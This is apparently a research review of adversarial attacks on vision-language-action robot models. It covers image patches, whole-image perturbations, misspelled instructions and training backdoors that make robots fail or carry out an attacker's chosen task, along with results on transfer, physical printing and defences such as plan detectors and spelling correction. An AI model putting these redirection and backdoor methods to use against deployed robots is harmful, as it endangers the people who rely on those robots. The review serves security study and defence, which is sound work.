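Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that the reported robustness of flow-matching models is "largely illusory". They cite Guo and colleagues for this report, which is a little unfair because that study never claimed to test calculated image attacks. Tae and Lee's own experiments are better evidence for their argument. They attacked π0 and its successor π0.5 with a square patch at the bottom of the robot's wrist-camera image, where the gripper appears. On π0 the patch was 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image.

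The search uses PGD to maximise

average over images of ‖v(A₀, o⁺) − v(A₀, o)‖²

where o⁺ is the same observation with the patch added. A₀ is the starting noise, so the loss depends only on the velocity at the first of the ten steps. Each round of the search needs one pass through the network in each direction, and there is no need to run the other nine steps. Tae and Lee ran 500 rounds on 696 images from one LIBERO set, then used the resulting patch unchanged on all four.

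The attack was compared with UADA and with EDPA, which attacks the vision encoder. In this comparison, the success rate is the share of tasks that the robot completed without the patch but failed with it. All patches on π0.5 and EDPA's patch on π0 were 64 by 64 pixels.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

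With the DRIFT patch in view, the robot closed its gripper after about four control steps on average in five recorded attempts. Without the patch, it did so after about 46, when it had reached the bowl it was supposed to pick up. With the patch, the arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the bowl averaged 18.6 cm. The attacker didn't choose this behaviour, although it looks purposeful, because the attack is untargeted and its loss only rewards a change in velocity.

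Tae and Lee argue that it is enough to concentrate the search for a patch on the first step, because an early error affects every later step. To test this, they showed the model the patch at a single step and the clean image at all the others. The error from an early step first shrank, then grew about threefold. In an actual attack, however, the patch stays in the image for all ten steps, so it may also disturb later steps directly.

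A simpler reason the first step matters is that the starting noise contains no information about the right action, so the model has only the observation to go on. In a perfectly trained model, the velocity at that point equals the average of the actions that suit the observation, minus the noise. The noise is the same with and without the patch, so it cancels out, and DRIFT's loss becomes the squared distance between two average actions, which is close to UADA's objective. By the last steps, the unfinished action already contains most of the answer. Patches optimised for any one of the first six steps spoiled nearly every task, while those optimised for any one of the last four spoiled almost none.

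If that is right, the main advantage of DRIFT may be a better gradient. The version of UADA in this test compares the finished actions, so its gradient must pass back through all ten steps, and such long calculations are a known cause of gradient masking. UADA's results on π0.5 also varied widely between three runs of the search. On one LIBERO set, the mean was 33% and the standard deviation 47 points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. UADA's loss can apparently break the model when the search goes well. Tae and Lee also wrote these versions of the rival attacks themselves, so the original designers might get better results from them.

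Including more than the first step in DRIFT's loss made the attack weaker. Success on π0 fell from 99.8% with the first step alone to 77.5% with the first three and 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients, since a change to the patch that increases the error at the first step may reduce it at the last. The cosine similarity between those two gradients was about −0.35, so if they were equally long, their sum would be only 57% as long as if they pointed in the same direction.

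The evidence that conflicting gradients cause these failures is mixed. Over the first three steps, the gradients hardly conflict, and the length of their sum is 94% of its maximum possible value. PGD also uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a shorter gradient does no harm unless its direction changes too. But when Tae and Lee removed the conflicting parts of the gradients, the success rate with three or five steps returned to 100%, while with all ten steps it rose only from 15% to 31%.

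The patch needs a fair amount of contrast to work. Tae and Lee limited how far its pixels could depart from a starting image. Patches had little effect up to a limit of ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, with at most 8.2% of tasks failing. At ε = 0.1, 97% failed. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 0.03, so a patch this size would do almost nothing under it. π0 may still be vulnerable to faint perturbations of the whole image, which would give the attacker 49 times as many pixels to change.

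Saving the image as a medium-quality JPEG cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and an attack that accounted for the compression raised it to 28.7%.

All of these results come from simulations in which the attacker had full access to the model's weights during the search. Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide that someone could put on a gripper, but they pasted it into the images digitally. A real sticker would have to keep working despite changes in lighting, focus and printing.

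### Moving a finished patch to another model

DRIFT's patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, even though the two models come from the same family and generate actions in the same way. A shared action format is therefore not enough for a patch to transfer well. A 32-pixel patch computed on π0 made π0.5 fail 0.4% of its tasks. Enlarging the patch to 64 pixels raised this to 8.9%, not much more than the 6.5% for a patch of random pixels of the same size. A patch computed on π0.5 made π0 fail 24.7% of its tasks.

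The 2024 patches also worked mainly on closely related models. Wang and colleagues computed them on one version of OpenVLA, and the patches stopped three other versions trained on different sets of tasks. The supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes a test on LLaRA, an unrelated VLA, in a different simulator. Without a patch, LLaRA failed 10%, 12%, 21% and 66% of the time at four levels of difficulty. The best patch at each level raised these rates to 16%, 27%, 29% and 76%. The supplement calls these increases significant but doesn't compare them with the effect of a random patch, which had raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 5 points.

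Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one robot, seen from a few camera angles, may learn to rely on that robot's appearance. A patch that imitates the robot's joints might then have little effect on a model trained on another robot.

An attack can avoid the differences in action format by targeting the vision encoder instead of the actions, as many transfer attacks on VLMs do. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this with EDPA, whose loss pushes the embeddings of the patched image away from those of the clean one and disturbs their similarity to the instruction's embeddings. According to Tae and Lee, the original work found that these patches transfer between VLAs that generate actions differently. But in Tae and Lee's own tests, EDPA did worse than random pixels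 on π0.5, even when they computed the patch on that model's own encoder. Changing the embeddings evidently doesn't guarantee a change in the movement. A robot may need little more than the position of a bowl, whereas a VLM's description of a picture depends on most of what the encoder passes on.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2026) also presents universal patches designed to transfer between VLAs. Tae and Lee cite it but don't include it in their comparison, so their results don't show how its patches would perform on π0 or π0.5.

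Even on a single model, a patch may fail if the attacker hasn't seen enough of the task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the 2024 patches) consider an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of an attempt that may last for hundreds, and must then use one unchanging patch for the rest. They call the access grey-box, but the method uses the model's internal attention and gradients, so it is close to white-box.

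The method first finds the region of the last visible frame that gets the most attention from the words of the instruction, and puts a 42 by 42 pixel patch there. It then optimises the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names and to bend the arm's path. To bend the path, it tries 100 possible directions, picks the one that would put the sharpest curve in the path so far, and pushes the model's movements that way.

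On OpenVLA, patches made from 40 frames succeeded 81% of the time on average across the four LIBERO sets, and patches made from 10 frames succeeded 59% of the time. With 40 frames and the same 50 search steps, UADA, UPA and TMA succeeded 55% to 56% of the time. In the original study, which used 2,000 steps, these attacks stopped OpenVLA 90% to 100% of the time. Less information and a shorter search probably both contributed to the drop, but its exact size is uncertain because the two studies don't seem to measure success in the same way. With 10 frames, UADA scored 12% on the longest tasks, although OpenVLA had failed 46% of those tasks in 2024 without any patch.

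## Why is it harder to make a robot complete a task the attacker chose?

A patch that only has to make a robot fail at its task can push the arm the wrong way at every step, wherever the arm is. Redirecting the robot to another task is harder. If the user's instruction is "put the banana in the bowl" and the attacker wants the robot to switch on a toaster, the arm has to reach the toaster, find the lever and press it, while the model receives the user's instruction again at every step. In 2025, *AttackVLA* still treated targeted control of long tasks as an unsolved problem.

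Backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, can make a robot fail the user's task far more often than they make it complete the attacker's. In tests in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the best earlier backdoors made the user's task fail about 84% of the time but completed the attacker's task at most 15.5% of the time. The paper's own backdoor completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time. An attacker who can only change what the camera sees has a harder job.

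### Each action changes the next view

Before the robot starts, the attacker can predict the camera image fairly well. The perturbation changes the robot's first movement, which shifts the arm and perhaps an object, so the next image may be one the attacker never used when computing the perturbation. The perturbation has to work on that image too, and the resulting movement determines the third image.

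If a task takes 20 decisions and the perturbation gets each one right with probability 0.95, the robot completes the attacker's task with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An attacker who only wants failure may need just one bad decision. With the same numbers, at least one of the 20 goes wrong 64% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that the robot never recovers from a mistake. In practice, a robot that misses an object can often try again, which helps the attacker. Mistakes may also cluster, which leaves more runs with no mistakes for the same 95% average. However, a 95% rate measured on recorded images may not hold for the images the attack creates.

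Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a limit on how far such errors can carry the robot off course. Let eₖ be the difference, at step k, between the action the attacked robot takes and the one that would advance the attacker's task from the same position. After K steps, the distance from a successful run is at most

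L · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · eₖ

where k runs from 0 to K − 1, L measures how strongly an action affects the scene, and α is the most by which an existing gap can grow in one step. With α = 1.1 and 20 steps, an error in the first step can count 1.1¹⁹, or about six, times as much as the same error in the last. The errors in the sum are those at positions the attacked robot actually reaches, so a close match on recorded images guarantees nothing.

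Lin and colleagues handled this problem in video games by making a new plan and a new perturbation for every frame, but a printed patch has to stay the same throughout the task.

### Steering the robot's plan

Some VLAs produce a plan before they move. MolmoAct draws a path across the image, GraspVLA predicts a box around the object it will grasp, and InstructVLA writes the next part of the task in words. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, asked whether an attacker who controls the plan also controls the arm. (They are not the group that attacked Atari players.)

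Each model first received a plan for one task and an instruction for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. For the other two models, the plan and the instruction had roughly equal influence. A plan is a promising target for an attacker because it already specifies an object or a route, and the model can then produce movements that suit the arm's current position.

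TRAP computes a patch that makes the attacker's plan more probable, token by token, as in the attacks that make a VLM write a chosen sentence. A second loss term pulls the robot's movements towards those of the attacker's task. The target plan and movements both come from recordings of the unattacked robot. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which the robot completed the attacker's task when the attacker had full access to the model.

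| What the attack tries to match | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Movements only | 9.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Plan only | 49.5 | 4.0 | 69.0 | 40.9 |
| Plan and movements | 48.1 | 33.7 | 75.8 | 52.5 |

The patches worked almost as well on ten new arrangements of the objects, averaging 51.6%. But controlling the plan was not always enough to make the robot complete the task. Under the plan-only attack, InstructVLA could write the attacker's plan, yet its arm often repeated the same movements.

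With MolmoAct, the robot's behavior depended on the size of the patch. When the patch covered about 1.9% of the image, the robot mostly followed the user. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and it turned to the attacker's task only when the patch was larger. In a study of task failure, the 2.6% patch would have counted as a successful attack.

A defender can also check a visible plan. Huang and colleagues built simple detectors that compare the plan with the user's instruction. These rejected 87% to 93% of attacks, depending on the type of plan, but they also rejected 13% to 23% of ordinary plans, so they would often interrupt a robot's normal work. To avoid such a check, an attacker would have to change the robot's movements without changing its plan.

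### Correcting the attack as the robot moves

TRAP fixes its targets before the search begins. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACO, which updates its targets as the robot's path changes. TRACO runs the robot with the current perturbation and records the positions it reaches. At some of those positions, it gives the same model a clean image and the attacker's instruction, and uses the resulting action as the new target. It then adjusts the perturbation to make the model produce that action when given the user's instruction, and runs the robot again.

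TRACO also gives some positions more weight than others. If the robot fails to grasp an object, improving its placing movements may reduce the average error without bringing the task closer to completion. TRACO therefore compares the gripper's path with that of a successful run and puts the most weight on the point where the two separate. It keeps some weight on earlier positions, because an update that fixes the grasp can spoil the approach. In one example in the paper, three other perturbations matched the recorded movements more closely than TRACO's did, but all three failed and TRACO's succeeded.

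Ye and colleagues tested five VLAs in LIBERO. They had full access to each model and made a separate perturbation for each model and pair of tasks. In one pair, the user wanted cream cheese in a bowl and the attacker wanted the stove turned on. With ε = 8/255 over the whole image, the attack's average success rate on layouts used in the search was 46.9% with fixed targets and 85.2% with TRACO. On new layouts, the rates were 43.2% and 75.9%. Random noise of the same size almost never redirected the robot.

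Patches that covered about 3.5% of the image improved much less. The table gives success rates in per cent on new layouts, first with fixed targets and then with TRACO.

| Model | How it produces actions | Whole image | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | Flow matching | 45.6 / 79.6 | 54.0 / 67.2 |
| GR00T | Flow matching | 60.0 / 93.6 | 39.6 / 48.0 |
| LangForce | Flow matching | 77.6 / 81.6 | 68.8 / 68.4 |
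| FAST | Tokens | 8.8 / 45.2 | 45.2 / 51.6 |
| OFT | Direct calculation | 24.0 / 79.6 | 23.2 / 18.0 |
| Average | | 43.2 / 75.9 | 46.2 / 50.6 |

The average gain was 33 percentage points for whole-image perturbations and 4 for patches, and patches became less effective on OFT. The two kinds were tested on different pairs of tasks, so the results don't show which is stronger overall. But the large gain came from perturbations added digitally to every camera image in simulation, and an attacker who can only put an object in front of the robot has to rely on a patch.

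In TRAP's comparison, attacks that matched movements alone succeeded only 5.5% of the time on the three planning models, but they succeeded over 40% of the time on these five. Matching movements apparently works poorly on models that plan first, but reasonably well on several others.

A version of the test on PI isolated the effects of TRACO's two parts, using whole-image perturbations and new layouts. With fixed targets, the attack succeeded on 35.2% of runs. Fresh targets raised this to 54.8%, and also focusing on the point where the robot stalled raised it to 79.6%. Without this focus, 22% of the search's rounds undid some of the robot's earlier progress, compared with 8% for the full method. Also without this focus, keeping targets from earlier rounds alongside the fresh ones lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 30.0%, presumably because the robot no longer visited many of those positions.

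TRACO had the advantage on PI even though it used less computation, taking about 89 minutes per task compared with 396 for the attack with fixed targets. But the robot had to attempt the task about 50 times during the search, so an attacker would need a good simulation or plenty of undisturbed time with a similar robot.

### A small change to the wording

Puthumanaillam and colleagues left the image unchanged and altered a few letters of the instruction. In their main example, the user wants a bowl on the stove, and the altered instruction makes the robot put it on a plate. The altered instruction can differ from the original by at most 12 characters and must not name the attacker's goal. It must also pass automatic checks, including one by a language model, that it still expresses the user's command.

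The search uses the same idea as TRACO. It runs the robot with promising wordings, then checks which actions the same model would output at each position under the user's instruction and under the attacker's. Wordings that bring the robot's actions closer to those for the attacker's instruction go through to the next round. The search needs only the model's outputs, though it can use gradients when they are available.

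In simulation, the attack redirected nine VLAs between 82.8% and 97.5% of the time, usually by changing two to five characters. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached the attacker's goal and failed the user's. The researchers excluded pairs of tasks if the model could not complete both when given plain instructions.

These rates are higher than TRACO's, but the test was much easier. The search ran on the same simulated episode as the final test, with the same starting positions and settings for any randomness. It could try 16 wordings in each of eight rounds, or 128 in all. If an arbitrary misspelling had a 3% chance of sending the bowl to the plate, at least one of 128 independent attempts would do so 98% of the time. The main results don't compare the guided search with random misspellings, so it is hard to tell how much the guidance contributed.

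An experiment on π0.5 suggests that the misspellings work mainly by disrupting how the model processes the destination. When the researchers replaced the model's internal values for the misspelled destination with those for the correct word, its first actions no longer resembled the attacker's task. Restoring the values for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. Without a clear destination, the robot may go to another plausible one. The attacker's chosen outcome would then be easier to reach in a scene with only a few places to put a bowl.

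Fairly simple defenses also weaken the attack. On one set of tasks, correcting the spelling before the instruction reached π0.5 lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the closest entry on a list of approved commands lowered it to 7.4%, and the robot kept 94.2% of its ordinary success. But such a list would limit the robot to tasks that someone had anticipated.

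The researchers also searched for wordings on a real robot arm, and report that it then succeeded at the original tasks far less often. Unlike a patch, an altered instruction reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it.

### What a printed patch has to survive

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera changes the colours again. To allow for this, TRAP and TRACO used a model of how printed colours would look to the robot's camera. A flat patch also looks narrower from the side and smaller from further away. If the attacker knows where the camera and the patch will be, they can calculate the patch's shape in the image with standard geometry.

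Lighting and camera noise are less predictable. The usual answer is expectation over transformation, which Huang and colleagues credit to work by Athalye and others in 2018. Instead of optimising the patch for one image, the search minimises

average over t of L(F(t(X, δ)), target)

where δ is the patch and t is a randomly chosen way in which it might appear in the scene X, such as slightly darker or noisier. Suppose one patch has a loss of 0.1 in normal light but 5 in dim light and 5 in bright light, while another has a loss of 1 in all three. The averages are about 3.4 and 1, so the search prefers the second patch, although the first is better in normal light. Qin and colleagues made the same trade when they optimised audio perturbations over many simulated rooms.

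The robot's movement also makes this harder. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) argues that flat patches work poorly when the viewpoint changes, especially when the camera is on the robot's wrist and moves with it. The paper uses a three-dimensional adversarial object instead. Objects and the robot's arm can also cover part of a patch, so the visible part has to be enough for the attack to work.

In the real-world test of TRAP, the user asked GraspVLA to pick up a carrot and the attacker wanted it to pick up something else. With an uncovered patch on the table, the attack altered at least one planning step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. It is evidently much harder to keep the robot's plan changed until it finishes the task than to change the plan once.

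Huang and colleagues then used the patch as a tablecloth, with objects on top of it. The robot completed the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, and in 17 of 50 with a smoother version designed to look more like an ordinary picture. These rates are close to the 5 in 15 for the uncovered patch, so partly covering it doesn't necessarily defeat the attack.

Ye and colleagues tested TRACO on a small real arm controlled by GR00T. The user asked for a toy bee, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials. With TRACO's patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch computed with fixed targets. TRACO also did better in the simulations, but if the two patches were equally good, chance would produce a lead this large for TRACO about 13% of the time.

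### Natural-looking patches

All of these physical successes used visible patches. An ordinary shadow can change a surface's brightness by far more than the 8/255 allowed for a faint perturbation. TRACO's faint whole-image perturbations worked only in simulation, where they reached the model without being printed or photographed.

A visible patch may still escape notice if it looks like something that belongs in the room. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026; not the WebMirage group) presents DURA, which uses a diffusion model to redraw a harmless picture while steering it towards one that makes the robot take a chosen action. DURA's patches were smoother and more natural than those from earlier attacks on six automated measures, but these are weaker evidence than asking people whether they noticed anything.

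DURA's chosen actions are simple, such as staying still or moving forward. This largely avoids the closed-loop problem, because the attacker can keep the same target action wherever the arm is. The reported success rate counts any failed task as a success for the attack. On OpenVLA in simulation, it was 100% with full access and 86% when the attacker saw only the robot's predicted actions. With an ordinary picture in the same place, OpenVLA failed 39.5% of the time.

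The share of steps at which OpenVLA took the attacker's chosen action is a better measure of control. It rose from 25% without a patch to 82% with a patch made using full access to the model, and to 67% with a patch made without full access. Making a patch without full access took about 205,000 queries by default, so the attacker would need to be able to submit images to the model freely.

In a test on a real robot arm, a printed DURA patch made the arm stop while it was putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the patch was removed from view and stopped again when the patch came back. The patch interrupted the task but did not make the robot complete a different one. Han and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran.

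### New wordings and other models

A patch that redirects a robot may depend on the user's exact words. In simulation, TRAP and TRACO together succeeded 72.8% of the time on InstructVLA with the original instruction, but only 19.6% when the instruction was reworded and 16.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added. TRAP alone fell from 64.0% to 24.4%, so adding TRACO no longer helped.

Other models were less sensitive to rewording. TRACO's whole-image perturbations succeeded 81.2% of the time on average with reworded instructions and 85.2% with the originals. On the MolmoAct task that Huang and colleagues chose for this test, rewording lowered TRAP's success rate only from 72.0% to 70.6%. They suggest that InstructVLA is more sensitive because it plans in words, while MolmoAct plans with paths. Researchers overcame a similar weakness in attacks on VLMs by computing the perturbation for several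 questions at once, so the dependence on wording may not last.

Transfer to other models looks like a harder obstacle. Ye and colleagues tested their InstructVLA patches on a variant that makes no plan and also receives the arm's position. The success rate was at most 12.0% on familiar layouts and 8.0% on new ones. The success rate of TRAP's MolmoAct patches fell from 48% to 18% on a version of the same model with different training. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports strong transfer across five robot policies, but its patch disrupts tasks. The attacker places the patch near an object to make the robot fail to handle it, but doesn't choose what the robot does instead.

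Closed-loop optimisation has therefore made the most progress on the problem it was designed for. An attacker with the model's weights and an environment for testing the attack can now keep a perturbation effective as the robot leaves the recorded path, and can focus the optimisation on the stage where the task stalls. The benefit is much smaller for patches, and there is little evidence that it extends to models the attacker can't inspect.

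The method also depends on the robot's abilities. TRACO queries the model for how to continue the attacker's task from each new position, so it gets poor guidance if the model can't recover from there. It measures progress by the gripper's position, which doesn't show whether the gripper is holding anything. The tasks in these tests were mostly short, such as picking up one object instead of another, and the robots already knew how to do them. The same perturbation would have many more chances to fail in a task with many dependent stages.
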